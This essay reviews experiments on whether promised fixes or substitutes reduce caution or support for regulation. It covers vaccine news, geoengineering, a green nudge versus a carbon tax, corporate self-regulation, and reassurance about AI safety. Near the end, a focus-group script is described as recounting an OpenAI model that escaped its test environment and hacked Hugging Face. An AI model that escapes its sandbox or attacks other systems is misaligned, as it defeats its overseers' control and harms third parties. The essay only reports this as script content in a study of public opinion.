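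Economists had made this prediction before the experiment. Responding to news of the Pfizer vaccine, Miltos Makris said in the University of Kent's *We must also be aware of a potential economic downturn* that people would be more likely to follow distancing rules if they expected a vaccine. In a later mathematical model, from *Rational social distancing in epidemics with uncertain vaccination timing*, the incentive to keep away from others is likewise stronger the sooner the vaccine is due and the more certain its date.

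Andersson and colleagues think the Swedes relaxed because they became optimistic. Those who read the news first agreed more (by 0.15 SD) that life in February would look as it had before the pandemic. They also tended to expect a shorter pandemic, though that difference was not significant. But a calculating person who expects the pandemic to end soon should be more careful, so that expectation can't explain the result by itself. The researchers suggest that good news improves people's mood, which makes risks seem smaller, or that thinking about normal life makes people impatient for it.

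The second suggestion points to a weakness in the design. The people who read the news first also answered the questions about when life would return to normal before they described their plans, while the others answered them afterwards. Picturing an ordinary February might have made people impatient even without the news. A third group could have settled this by answering the February questions first and reading about the vaccines last.

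### After the real announcement

Most Swedes had presumably heard about the vaccines by December, so the experiment tested a detailed reminder. Hargreaves Heap, Koop and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of the news itself in *Good news reduces trust in government and its efficacy*. They had just surveyed people in the United States and Britain when Pfizer and BioNTech announced on 9 November 2020 that their vaccine was 90 percent effective. From 19 to 22 November, they surveyed new people recruited with the same quotas. The two rounds covered 1,381 Americans and 1,236 Britons.

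Willingness to follow the COVID-19 guidelines hardly changed after the announcement. On a four-point scale, it was 0.03 points lower among Americans, with a range from about −0.14 to +0.08, and almost the same among Britons. Whether this contradicts the Swedish result depends on the standard deviation (SD) of the answers. The American data make a fall of 0.19 SD unlikely if the SD was 1 point, but not if it was 0.7 points.

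The news doesn't seem to have reassured people either. They rated the disease as about equally serious before and after it, and Americans were, if anything, slightly more concerned afterwards. But trust in government fell, by 0.14 points in the United States and 0.12 in Britain on a four-point scale. The researchers suggest that people who could put their hopes in scientists had less need to believe in their government, or that politicians looked incompetent by comparison. Lower trust could eventually make people less willing to accept restrictions, but there was no sign of that within two weeks.

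This comparison is less reliable than a randomised experiment. Infections were rising quickly in the United States that month, which may have made people more careful and hidden a drop in caution caused by the news. Britain had entered a second lockdown a few days before the announcement. The Swedish experiment better isolates the effect of the information, but the November surveys are closer to how people hear such news in practice.

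*Public perceptions of non-adherence to pandemic protection measures by self and others* reports that participants in British focus groups held after the announcement expected the prospect of a vaccine to make other people careless, but none said it would make them less careful themselves. Members of environmental groups had given Corner and Pidgeon similar answers about geoengineering. Such answers are poor evidence of how the speakers themselves would behave, since few people want to tell a group of strangers that they plan to break the rules.

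### Behaviour during the rollout

Once vaccinations began, researchers could observe what people did, but they mostly studied people who had already been offered a vaccine. Vaccinated people have a good reason to go out more because they have real protection, so if they do, it is little evidence of how people respond to promises.

Even so, the best of these studies found no drop in caution. South Korea set vaccine eligibility by exact date of birth, so researchers could compare people of almost the same age who became eligible at different times. Hwang, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk compensation after COVID‐19 vaccination*, found no increase in risky behaviour in data from credit card companies and airlines. They reported in a 2023 working paper that eligibility substantially increased vaccination, so people ignoring the offer can't explain the null result. In Britain, Wright, Steptoe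 and colleagues (2021), in *Do people reduce compliance with COVID-19 guidelines following vaccination?*, followed adults from October 2020 to March 2021 and found that compliance rose whether or not they had been vaccinated.

Other studies, by contrast, found less caution after vaccination. Yamamura, Kosaka and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of the COVID-19 vaccine on preventive behaviors*, surveyed the same Japanese people every month and found that those aged 40 or under were more likely to go out once vaccinated. The economist Solomon Polachek and his co-authors found a "lulling effect", in which vaccinated people took up some risky activities. People in both studies could choose when to get vaccinated, so vaccination may not have caused the change. Someone planning a holiday, for example, may get vaccinated before the trip.

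Two British studies come closer to testing the effect of a promised vaccine, because they include people who were still waiting for one. Scimex's *High vaccination rates may mean more lockdown rule-breakers* describes research using mobile phone data, which showed more mixing between households in England by mid-February 2021, while the lockdown was still in force. The rise coincided with an announcement that the most vulnerable people had been vaccinated. The researchers think people may have felt safer, but they also mention lockdown fatigue, and they had no comparison group to separate the two explanations.

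In July 2021, participants in the other study, *Risk Compensation* (2026), placed cartoon figures at the distance they would want to keep in various situations. Among those not yet fully vaccinated, people with more faith in the vaccines kept greater distances, as the economic theory predicts. But unvaccinated people who intended to get vaccinated preferred smaller distances than others, which fits the theory less well. These are correlations, and modest ones.

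In *Human mobility increased with vaccine coverage*, a study of 107 countries, a rise of 10 percentage points in vaccination went with a rise of 1.4 to 4.3 points in visits to places such as shops and workplaces. Government decisions may explain some of this increase. Auld and Toxvaerd (2021), in *The Great COVID-19 Vaccine Rollout*, found that countries that vaccinated quickly also relaxed their restrictions relative to slower ones. They infer that policymakers treated vaccines as a substitute for restrictions. That may well have been sensible, since new infections also fell in those countries. The finding shows that a fix can displace prevention through government decisions, which surveys of the public can't measure, even if public attitudes stay the same. Olaf Corry suspected this of geoengineering.

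### Remedies for debt and smoking

Bolton, Cohen and Bloom (2006), in *Does Marketing Products as Remedies Create "Get Out of Jail Free Cards"?*, studied advertising for products that reduce a risk or its consequences, such as debt consolidation loans and aids for giving up smoking. In a series of experiments, these messages made the risk seem smaller and increased people's intentions to behave riskily. The effects were stronger among people who already had the problem, the group the remedies were meant to help.

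By contrast, people who weren't attracted to the risky behaviour took the existence of a remedy as further evidence that the behaviour was dangerous, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review. Researchers have proposed a similar alarm to explain crowding in after news of geoengineering.

The two American experiments on geoengineering don't show a similar split on climate change, because their results conflict on whose support rises. In such a split, news of a fix would reassure people who are attached to driving and flying, and alarm people who already worry about emissions.

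A likely reason for the difference is that smokers can buy nicotine patches themselves and get all the pleasure of smoking in the meantime, whereas voters can't buy stratospheric particles and get no immediate pleasure from opposing a carbon tax in a survey. The strength of the remedy may matter too. In later work by Bolton, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, people relaxed about diet and exercise when they took a drug for a condition such as high cholesterol, but much less when they took a supplement, apparently because they saw the drug as removing the risk.

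### Faith in scientific progress

Meijers and Rutjens (2014), in *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour*, told people that science in general was advancing quickly, rather than describing a particular fix. They ran four experiments on Dutch students, most of them women. Three used invented newspaper articles. One article described science as rapidly defeating disease and solving climate problems with inventions such as electric cars and floating cities. The other described progress as real but often too slow for urgent problems.

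The table gives results from the manuscript version, a chapter in the thesis by Rutjens. The last column converts each difference into standard deviations.

| Students | Outcome | Fast progress | Slow progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | Sense of disorder (1 to 7) | 3.49 | 4.01 | −0.5 SD |
| 41 | Environmental attitudes and intentions (1 to 7) | 5.15 | 5.95 | −1.0 SD |
| 41 | Organic products chosen, out of 6 | 1.95 | 3.10 | −0.6 SD |
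| About 42 | Time running pollution filters in an imaginary factory | 70% | 83% | −0.8 SD |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for organic products, which narrowly misses the threshold (p = 0.055). The last row covers only half of the 84 students in that experiment. The other half first recalled an event they had fully controlled, and among them the articles made no significant difference, as compensatory control theory predicts.

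In the remaining experiment, 106 participants rearranged jumbled words into sentences about either order or chaos, instead of reading an article. Those who formed sentences about chaos then gave answers that were about 0.5 SD more environmentally friendly.

These effects are much larger than any in the climate surveys, possibly because the samples were small. With 41 people, a difference has to exceed about 0.6 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2 SD, an experiment of this size would usually fail to detect it, and any statistically significant estimate would be at least three times too large. There seems to be no direct replication.

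None of the experiments included a neutral article, so they can't show whether praise of science made people less active or doubt about science made them more active. The manuscript was titled *Questioning science fosters sustainable behavior*, while the published title described the same comparison from the opposite direction. The factory experiment gives some support to the manuscript's title. Students who first recalled being in control ran the filters 72 to 76 percent of the time, close to the 70 percent for students who only read about fast progress. Students who only read about slow progress ran them 83 percent of the time. If the students who recalled being in control are a fair baseline, doubt about science increased filter use more than optimism reduced it.

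The explanation is also uncertain, because the optimistic article described climate technologies. In the first experiment, its readers believed about 0.4 SD more strongly that science could solve climate-related problems. They may have thought that electric cars would solve part of the problem, which would be ordinary substitution and can be explained without a theory about order and chaos. An article about cancer drugs alone would have been a better test. The word puzzle avoids this problem, but it does not involve promised fixes.

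### How these fixes differ from geoengineering

The Swedes reacted to good news about as the moral hazard hypothesis predicts, while most people who read about geoengineering did not. The two fixes differ in many ways at once:

| | COVID-19 vaccine, December 2020 | Carbon removal | Solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Over 90% effective in trials | Works, but the possible scale is in doubt | Untested at scale |
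| Nearness | First approval within weeks | Decades for large amounts | Decades, if ever |
| Familiarity | A new example of a familiar thing | Forests familiar, machines not | Unfamiliar |
| Fear | Low for most people | Fairly low | High |
| Effect of balanced or factual news on prevention | −0.19 SD | Little or none | Close to zero |

Comparing the first and last columns cannot show which of the differences between them matters, but the results on carbon removal help to assess the role of fear. Carbon removal is less alarming than geoengineering, yet news of it also had little effect on support for climate policy, so fear is probably not the only reason for the null results on geoengineering.

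The evidence on certainty is better, because researchers have varied it while keeping the technology the same. In the game with risky geoengineering, players contributed far less when the technology was reliable. Support for emissions cuts was also weaker after Raimi and colleagues' major-solution article than after their partial-solution one, although those articles differed in how much the fix would achieve, which isn't quite the same as its certainty. Both results suggest that a vaccine's 90 percent success rate influenced the Swedes' reaction.

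Familiarity looks less important in making fixes reassuring, though the evidence is thin. Planting forests was the most familiar method in the 2017 carbon removal experiment, but only the less familiar methods seemed to reassure people.

No experiment seems to have given people different arrival dates for the same fix. Vaccines were closer to approval by December, but comparing the November surveys with the Swedish experiment would not isolate the effect of timing, because the countries, questions and methods also differed. An experiment could describe one hypothetical vaccine and randomly vary both its chance of success and its arrival date. In theory, an earlier date should make people more careful. If it made them less careful, impatience or good mood would be a more likely cause than a calculation about risk.

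The experiment differed from those on carbon taxes in the type of precaution as well as the promised fix. By December 2020, Swedes had lived with the pandemic for most of a year, and dropping a precaution would let them see friends or travel again immediately. Opposing a carbon tax in a survey brings no such immediate benefit. Andersson and colleagues also asked people what they would do themselves, and a person who plans to see more of her friends may still want the government to close restaurants. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence about private caution than about support for strict rules.

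## Promises that make regulation seem unnecessary

Americans are less likely to choose a carbon tax when they can also choose a milder policy that costs them almost nothing. Like a promised technological fix, the milder policy gives people a cheaper way to address the same problem. Companies make a similar offer when they promise to regulate themselves, for example on plastic packaging or AI safety. Experiments on these substitutes have found a clearer drop in support for stricter policy than experiments on solar geoengineering have, although the effect of a company's promise depends a good deal on what the company promises.

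### A green nudge and a carbon tax

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested whether a nudge, which steers people towards a choice without removing the alternatives, reduced support for a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Under the nudge, the government would require large electricity companies to enrol customers in green energy plans, but customers could opt out. The six experiments, published in 2019, had about 4,400 participants.

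Participants in the first experiment read about both the tax and the nudge and imagined that they were policymakers. Half could introduce the tax or do nothing. The other half could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither. The researchers counted anyone who chose the tax, alone or with the nudge, as supporting it. Support for the tax was 70 percent when it was the only policy offered and 55 percent when the nudge was also offered, even though participants could choose both.

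In three later experiments, Hagmann and colleagues instead varied whether people decided on the tax before they saw the nudge or decided on the nudge first.

| Experiment | People compared | Tax support without the nudge, or before it | Tax support with the nudge, or after it | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% | 0.025 |
| Repeat | 401 | 72% | 63% | 0.069 |
| Repeat, stressing the tax's cost to consumers | 399 | 46% | 38% | 0.114 |
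| New sample, stressing the cost | 402 | 45% | 26% | <0.001 |
| Order varied | 409 | 61% | 43% | <0.001 |
| Order varied, policy-school graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% | 0.001 |
| Order varied, new sample | 379 | 70% | 60% | 0.064 |

Support was lower in all seven comparisons, though three of the differences were not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers' pooled estimate is a fall of 0.30 SD (range 0.22 to 0.37), or about 15 percentage points. This is larger than the 0.19 SD fall in planned precautions among Swedes who read about vaccines.

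To test whether people just dislike introducing two policies at once, the researchers offered some participants a nudge about pensions alongside the carbon tax. Support for the tax was 44 percent with or without the nudge, so a substitute has to address the same problem to reduce support. The experiment that set carbon capture beside renewable energy had no such control. The effect also appears outside climate policy. Support for expanding Social Security, the American state pension, was 59 percent among people who decided on it first and 41 percent among those who had first considered automatic enrolment in a workplace savings plan.

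The first design probably overstates how many people wanted the tax. The researchers told participants who could choose only the tax that nothing else would pass if they rejected it. Someone who wanted some climate policy might have accepted the tax reluctantly, but chosen the nudge when it was available. The experiments that varied the order are less open to this objection. In the first, everyone knew from the start that they would evaluate two climate policies, and support for the tax was still 18 points lower when the nudge came first.

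Reading about solar geoengineering did not reduce support for a carbon tax in the American vote. If anything, support was slightly higher among people who had read about it. The nudge was more tempting than geoengineering because participants could introduce it themselves, it had no frightening side effects, and it was ready to use. All the choices were hypothetical, and most participants came from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

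### Telling people how little the nudge achieves

Participants overestimated the nudge's effectiveness. On a scale from 1 to 5, people in the first experiment rated the nudge 3.23 and the tax 3.16, although the tax would cut emissions far more. Even the policy-school graduates, about half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy, rated the nudge slightly higher. Participants also considered the nudge much less painful, so someone who mistakenly believes it is at least as effective as the tax has a good reason to prefer it.

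In their last experiment, Hagmann and colleagues corrected it. They divided 757 people into four groups:

- People who decided on the tax first supported it at a rate of 70 percent.
- Among people who decided on the nudge first, 60 percent supported the tax.
- A third group also saw the nudge first, but read that it would have a small total effect and that most emissions come from other sources. Of these, 72 percent supported the tax.
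- The last group saw the nudge first and read that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes. Here support was 73 percent.

Both pieces of information significantly raised support compared with the second group. Learning how little the nudge would do hardly reduced support for the nudge itself, which was 79 percent, compared with 82 percent without that information. Markusson and colleagues advise communicators to say how little carbon removal can contribute, and these results support that advice better than any of the experiments on removal do.

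It is still one experiment, and it lacked two useful comparison groups. Nobody read about the size of the remaining emissions without first seeing the nudge, so the correction may have worked partly by reminding people how big the problem is. Nobody read about lower taxes without seeing the nudge either, and a tax that pays for cuts in other taxes is more attractive with or without a nudge, so that result doesn't show that cost causes the crowding out. An earlier result suggests it may not, since the nudge lowered support by about 8 points whether or not the researchers stressed the tax's cost.

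### Companies that regulate themselves

Companies may do more than the law requires to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that "investment in onerous regulations is unnecessary", the political economist Neil Malhotra explains in a piece for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019). Research on whether this works is fairly new, and Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) call it small but growing in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*

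*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary programmes made voters, environmental activists and government officials less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The results for officials and activists are the most interesting because these groups write laws or campaign for them.

The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, perhaps because people were responding to the larger total reduction in pollution rather than to the unanimity. If ten companies of equal size can each cut their pollution by 20 percent, total pollution falls by 10 percent when five take part and by 20 percent when all ten do. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing an industry in which half the companies cut pollution by 40 percent with one in which all of them cut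 it by 20 percent.

Either way, this strategy is difficult for companies because it needs wide participation. Each company benefits from weaker pressure for a law whether or not it joins, so each is tempted to leave the expense to the others.

Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, tested the promise of corporate self-regulation as an alternative to an actual ballot measure. Switzerland's Responsible Business Initiative would have made companies based there liable in Swiss courts for damage to people and the environment abroad. In a representative sample of 1,564 people, about 60 percent initially supported state intervention. Corporate self-regulation reduced that support, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially.

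In *What does the public think about corporate responsibility?* (2019), which appears to describe the same research, 60 percent of respondents said they would vote for the initiative, and the predicted share fell to between 50 and 55 percent if companies took strong voluntary measures. A fall of 5 to 10 points is smaller than most of those caused by the nudge, but it can matter in a close vote. In November 2020, 50.7 percent of Swiss voters backed the initiative, but it failed because it won a majority in only 8 of the 26 cantons, according to *Vote on Responsible Business Initiative* (2020), an article by economiesuisse, a business federation that welcomed the outcome. The vote doesn't confirm the experiment, because two years of campaigning and a weaker counter-proposal from the government came between them.

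The American and Swiss findings differ somewhat. Modest programmes were enough to reduce support for regulation in the American research, while only credible ones had much effect in the Swiss research. The findings are compatible if a modest promise can be credible, and people may find a promise more credible when a whole industry makes it. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments also differed in country, issue and wording.

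It can be reasonable to want a law less after companies have acted. Kolcava (2022) gives two reasons in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*: voluntary action leaves less harm for a law to prevent, and it makes each further improvement more expensive. Suppose an industry can cut its first 20 tonnes of waste for $10 a tonne and the next 20 for $30 a tonne. A law requiring a further cut of 20 tonnes would cost $200 if the companies have done nothing, but $600 if they have already cut the first 20 tonnes. A voter could reasonably support the law in the first case and oppose it in the second. But she would be mistaken to oppose it because of cuts the companies claimed and didn't make.

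### When critics call it greenwashing

Kolcava tested what happens when somebody accuses the companies of exactly that. His 2,112 participants, representative of Swiss adults in age, gender, education and region, read about either disposable plastic in supermarkets or carbon dioxide from imported cars. He told all of them that government measures could be costly to consumers, then randomly gave them one of three texts:

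- The *placebo* described a procedure in the Swiss parliament.
- The *self-regulation* text described what companies were already doing and promising. Supermarkets, for example, promised to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes by the end of 2020, almost 5 percent of the plastic waste from Swiss households.
- The *greenwashing* text repeated those promises and added a critical magazine article. In the supermarket version, experts said that disposable paper products were no better for the environment than plastic ones, and the article called green claims frequently "a bold lie".

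People exposed to the accusation rated voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale (0.41 SD) than the placebo group did. They also agreed more strongly (by 0.48 points, 0.24 SD) that protecting the environment was not in the companies' economic interest.

But they wanted hardly any more regulation than the placebo group did. Neither their support for compulsory public reports nor their support for drastic legal limits differed significantly from that group's. With about 700 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval extends only about 0.1 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so the experiment would probably have detected a sizeable change. People who read both the promises and the accusation supported compulsory reports 0.16 points more than those who read only the promises, but this difference was significant only at the 10 percent level.

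One explanation is that the promise seems to have reduced support very little on average, which left little for the accusation to restore. That average may hide opposite reactions. People on the left, and people who cared more about the environment, supported regulation less after reading about the companies' promises. People on the right supported it slightly more, though not significantly, and the accusation raised their support further.

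Kolcava suggests that a company's promise may make conservatives more supportive of a law because they see the law as a minimum standard that follows from what companies already do. For example, if most supermarkets already sold cage-free eggs, a practice mentioned in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019), a law requiring them would cost little and only the remaining supermarkets would have to change. But Kolcava found these differences by splitting his sample in several ways, and they need to be tested separately.

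The results also differed by subject. People already strongly supported limits on disposable products, so a ceiling effect may have hidden a rise in support. For cars, the accusation raised support for compulsory reports by 0.27 points compared with the promises alone (significant at 5 percent). It also lowered people's estimates of what regulation would cost consumers, which fits the example of the two waste laws, where regulation is cheaper if companies haven't yet made the easy cuts.

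### News that emissions have stopped growing

People may relax when they hear that things are already improving, as well as when they are promised future improvements. In 2014, global carbon emissions didn't grow for the first time in 40 years. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) asked whether telling people this would motivate them to help cut emissions further.

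*A cautionary note about messages of hope* reports a first study of 574 people and a main experiment with 431. In the main experiment, participants read an optimistic, a pessimistic or a neutral message about progress in reducing emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk from climate change and less distressed than those who read the pessimistic one, and the message did less to increase their motivation. It also failed to make people feel more capable of doing something about the problem, which was the benefit its supporters expected.

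The paper's subtitle claims that focusing on progress "weakens mitigation motivation", but this comparison doesn't establish that. As in the Dutch experiments on scientific progress, the gloomy news may have raised motivation while the good news had no effect. Only a comparison with the neutral group can settle this. The groups were also small, with about 144 people in each, so the 95 percent confidence interval for a difference extends about 0.23 SD on either side of the estimate. The explanation that people felt less motivated because they felt less at risk has the common weakness that perceived risk was not randomly assigned.

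Other research suggests that hope may increase support for regulation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes an experiment in which everyone read the same facts about global warming, followed by either apocalyptic warnings or possible solutions, such as new technology to reduce emissions. People who read about solutions were more willing to believe in global warming and had more faith that science could solve it. Stronger belief in global warming should raise support for a carbon tax, but more faith in a scientific solution should lower it. Smith and Leiserowitz found in 2014 that more hopeful people were more supportive of climate policy, but this is a correlation, and people may feel hopeful because they are already active.

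### Belief, trust or a sense of progress

The best-supported explanation for crowding out is that people believe the substitute works. When Hagmann and colleagues told participants how little the nudge would achieve, participants' rating of its effectiveness fell from 3.13 to 2.44 and support for the tax recovered. The Swiss finding that only credible initiatives made much difference is also consistent with this explanation.

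Belief in the promised fix can't fully explain the effect, however. Hagmann and colleagues found that the nudge also discouraged people who knew that the tax was more effective, and crowding out wasn't consistently stronger among those who rated the nudge higher. In Kolcava's experiment, confidence in companies' measures fell by 0.41 SD, but policy views barely changed. Timing may explain part of the contrast. The Americans learned that the nudge was weak just before choosing whether to add a tax to it, which made the gap hard to ignore. The Swiss learned that companies were exaggerating and had to work out for themselves what this implied for the law.

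Crowding out doesn't require trust in a company, because the nudge that reduced support was a government policy and involved no company promise. Such trust may still matter when the substitute is a promise. Kolcava and Bernauer (2021) surveyed 1,677 Swiss people for *Greening the Economy through Voluntary Private Sector Initiatives or Government Regulation?* and found that those who saw the state and business as working well together preferred self-regulation. But political leaning alone could produce that pattern, since right-leaning people in Kolcava's later experiment both thought better of companies' efforts and supported regulation less.

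People can also feel goodwill towards a company and still want it regulated. According to *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives*, a summary from the Swiss research programme that included this work (NRP 73), citizens were willing to reward voluntary action with softer enforcement but still supported robust regulation.

The remaining possibility is that people feel that they, or somebody else, have done enough. Werfel reported in 2017 that reminding people of the energy they had already saved lowered their support for government action on climate change, particularly when they thought progress was sufficient. Hagmann and colleagues' results are evidence against the simplest version of this idea, in which any good deed reduces support. Most people who read that the nudge was weak still chose it, and so had done something about the climate, but they supported the tax as much as people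 who had not seen the nudge. Choosing the tax first didn't reduce support for the nudge either. A feeling of *sufficient* progress is harder to rule out, because it is nearly the same as believing that the substitute works.

Trust in a company probably matters mostly because it leads voters to believe the company's promise, since they can't inspect a supermarket's waste or a factory's emissions themselves. Researchers could test this by having an independent inspector confirm the results of a company that people distrust. If support for a law then fell as much as it does for a trusted company, voters would be responding to the results, and a company's bad reputation would do little to keep its efforts from crowding out support for the law.

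## Experiments on reassurance about AI

No published experiment seems to have tested whether telling people that AI systems will solve alignment, or that safety research is succeeding, changes how much regulation they want. The closest experiments tested other kinds of reassurance. Americans who read that AI could save energy wanted slightly less environmental regulation of AI companies, though chance could explain the difference. People who read that an AI project had safeguards supported it only a little more than people who read nothing about safeguards. A promise about alignment would also reach a public that already worries about AI and distrusts the companies building it, as polls from late 2026 show.

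### Good news about AI and the climate

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned Americans to five groups. The final sample was 2,142 people. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, or by 40 percent if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon electricity. Two other groups read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. In each pair, one text cited a scientist's work and the other cited a news article. The fifth group read nothing.

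As in automated alignment, AI is both the source of the harm and part of the proposed remedy. But participants read only that AI would save energy in buildings, not that AI itself would use less electricity. The table shows how far each kind of news moved average answers from those of the group that read nothing, on scales from −100 to 100.

| Outcome | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
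| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Belief that AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 | −10.5 |

In their abstract, Brodeur and colleagues report that the good news lowered support for regulation, but the 4.2-point fall was not significant at the 5 percent level. They had predicted a fall and used a one-sided test, which counts only chance results in the predicted direction. The p-value was 0.069, and an ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.14. By a rough calculation, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 1. If the groups were about equal in size, the estimate is roughly −0.09 standard deviations, half the fall in planned precautions among Swedes who read about vaccines.

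The version that cited a news article did produce a significant fall of 6.0 points (one-sided p = 0.034). There is little reason to trust this result over the combined one, because the source of the message made no significant difference to views on regulation.

People who read the good news and people who read the bad news differed by nearly 10 points on regulation. This difference is clearer than the difference between either group and the group that read nothing. Merely being reminded of AI's environmental effects can't explain it, because both groups were reminded. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from reassurance and how much from alarm.

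Beliefs moved much more than policy views, as in the four-group experiment on geoengineering. For every 10 points that either kind of news shifted beliefs about AI and the environment, support for regulation shifted about 2 points in the opposite direction. Support for regulation was also already high, averaging 42 in the group that read nothing. Most people who became more hopeful about AI's environmental effects therefore still wanted stricter rules for AI companies.

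It is unclear why support for rules would fall. Readers may have concluded that AI does less environmental damage overall, which would be ordinary substitution, or they may just have come to like AI more. They became more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription (by 8.0 points, p = 0.021), even though the text was about buildings. But they didn't become significantly more hopeful about AI's effect on their lives, their work or humanity, so any general improvement in their view of AI was limited.

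Outside experiments, too, people who are more optimistic about AI tend to worry less about it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that 23 percent of people who strongly agreed that AI would make life easier were highly concerned about it becoming uncontrollable, compared with 64 percent of those who rejected the idea. This is a correlation, and worry may reduce optimism rather than the reverse. Support for legal requirements for AI was widespread, even among people who considered current regulation too strict, 73 percent of whom supported them.

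### A project with safeguards

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, tested a more direct kind of reassurance in May 2024. They surveyed American adults and researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and asked them to imagine that, ten years later, they worked at a technology company and had come to believe that its largest AI model had experiences of its own, such as pleasure or pain.

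Some participants read nothing more, some read that the company had safeguards and norms to make painful experiences less likely, and others read that it had none. All then rated the project from −2 ("strongly oppose") to 2 ("strongly support").

| Information about safeguards | Average, public | Public in favour | Public opposed | Average, AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in place | −0.70 | 21% | 60% | −0.60 |
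| Nothing said | 0.04 | 42% | 34% | 0.52 |
| In place | 0.25 | 48% | 30% | 0.54 |

Among the public, the gap between people told that the project had safeguards and people who heard nothing about safeguards is only 0.21 points. This comparison is the better measure of reassurance, because most people who hear a company announce a safety measure have not just learned that it had none. The largest gap, 0.95 points, is between the project with safeguards and the one without, but 0.74 points of it came from the news that there were no safeguards.

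That gap is about 0.16 SD, and a rough calculation gives a 95 percent range of −0.03 to +0.45 points. The researchers' answers differed by 0.02 points. When Dreksler and colleagues combined the two samples, they found no significant difference in support between respondents told there were safeguards and those told nothing, but being told there were none lowered support by about 0.9 points.

People who heard nothing may have assumed that a large company would have safeguards, in which case the announcement added little. They may instead have doubted that the safeguards would work. A promise about alignment would do little to reassure people who already expect someone to solve the problem, while doubters might still respond to better evidence. Asking the middle group what they had assumed would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

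The scenario differs from a promise about alignment in three ways. The safeguards protected the AI system from suffering, not people from the system. They were already in place, and participants rated a project rather than a law. Someone could support a project more because it has safeguards and still want a law that requires them. In the same survey, 85 percent of the public agreed that developers should start implementing safeguards now, and 66 percent wanted governments to regulate immediately.

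### Reading about AI risk and safety

A few other studies gave people texts about AI safety, though none promised that researchers would solve the problem. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read introductory material on AI risk, including an excerpt on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Afterwards they agreed slightly less that people overstate catastrophic risks and slightly more that researchers should be concerned, but the changes were too small to establish an effect. The results give no sign that learning about alignment research reassures experts, but the texts introduced the problem rather than announcing progress on it.

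*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) is one of the few experiments to measure whether people think safety testing works. Participants answered questions before and after reading passages that described chatbots or recommendation systems in human-like terms. The passages had at most modest immediate effects on a set of views that included confidence in safety testing and fear of losing control of AI. The researchers note that small effects could still build up if people encounter such language constantly. Nobody seems to have used the same questions to test how people respond to a text about successful safety research.

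In an argument that resembles moral hazard in reverse, some critics fear that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this and found that stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophes without lowering concern about present harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). People evidently don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide among the dangers of AI. The finding doesn't show whether news of a solution to one danger would make them worry less about the others.

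The consultancy Engagious, in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), came closer to testing a promise that AI will solve its own problems. In July and August 2026, it played scripts to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. An optimistic script promised large gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants doubted many of these claims, including that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use.

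This result seems to conflict with the energy experiment, where good news about AI and the environment changed beliefs a great deal. Those texts made a narrower claim about buildings, with specific figures and a cited source, and sweeping promises may be easier to reject. But focus groups are small, and participants can influence one another, so the dial tests can't show how many Americans would disbelieve such a script or whether hearing it would change their support for rules.

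Responses to the scripts that argued for safety rules also suggest that a concrete incident is more persuasive than a prediction. In July, participants heard that the heads of AI companies had warned of catastrophe, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible. The second script differed in other ways, so the incident may not fully explain the change.

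### When rules replace a ban

People may also want a ban less if they are offered rules instead. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 about data centres in their area. When the alternative was data centres with no rules specific to AI, 57 percent chose a ban and 21 percent chose to allow them. When the alternative was data centres with mandatory standards, support for the same ban fell to 38 percent, and 47 percent chose the regulated data centres. The standards covered safety, security and transparency, and came with promised job protections such as retraining.

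The institute describes its research as independent, but it argues in its report for mandatory standards over both a ban and a lack of regulation. That is a reason to look closely at how it paired the options.

The 19-point fall could occur without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 38 voters in every hundred like a ban best, and another 19 like rules best but would take a ban over no rules. All 57 would choose the ban in the first question, but only 38 would in the second. But in the experiments on the carbon tax and the green nudge, participants could choose both policies, so a fall in support for the tax meant that some people no longer wanted it in addition to the nudge.

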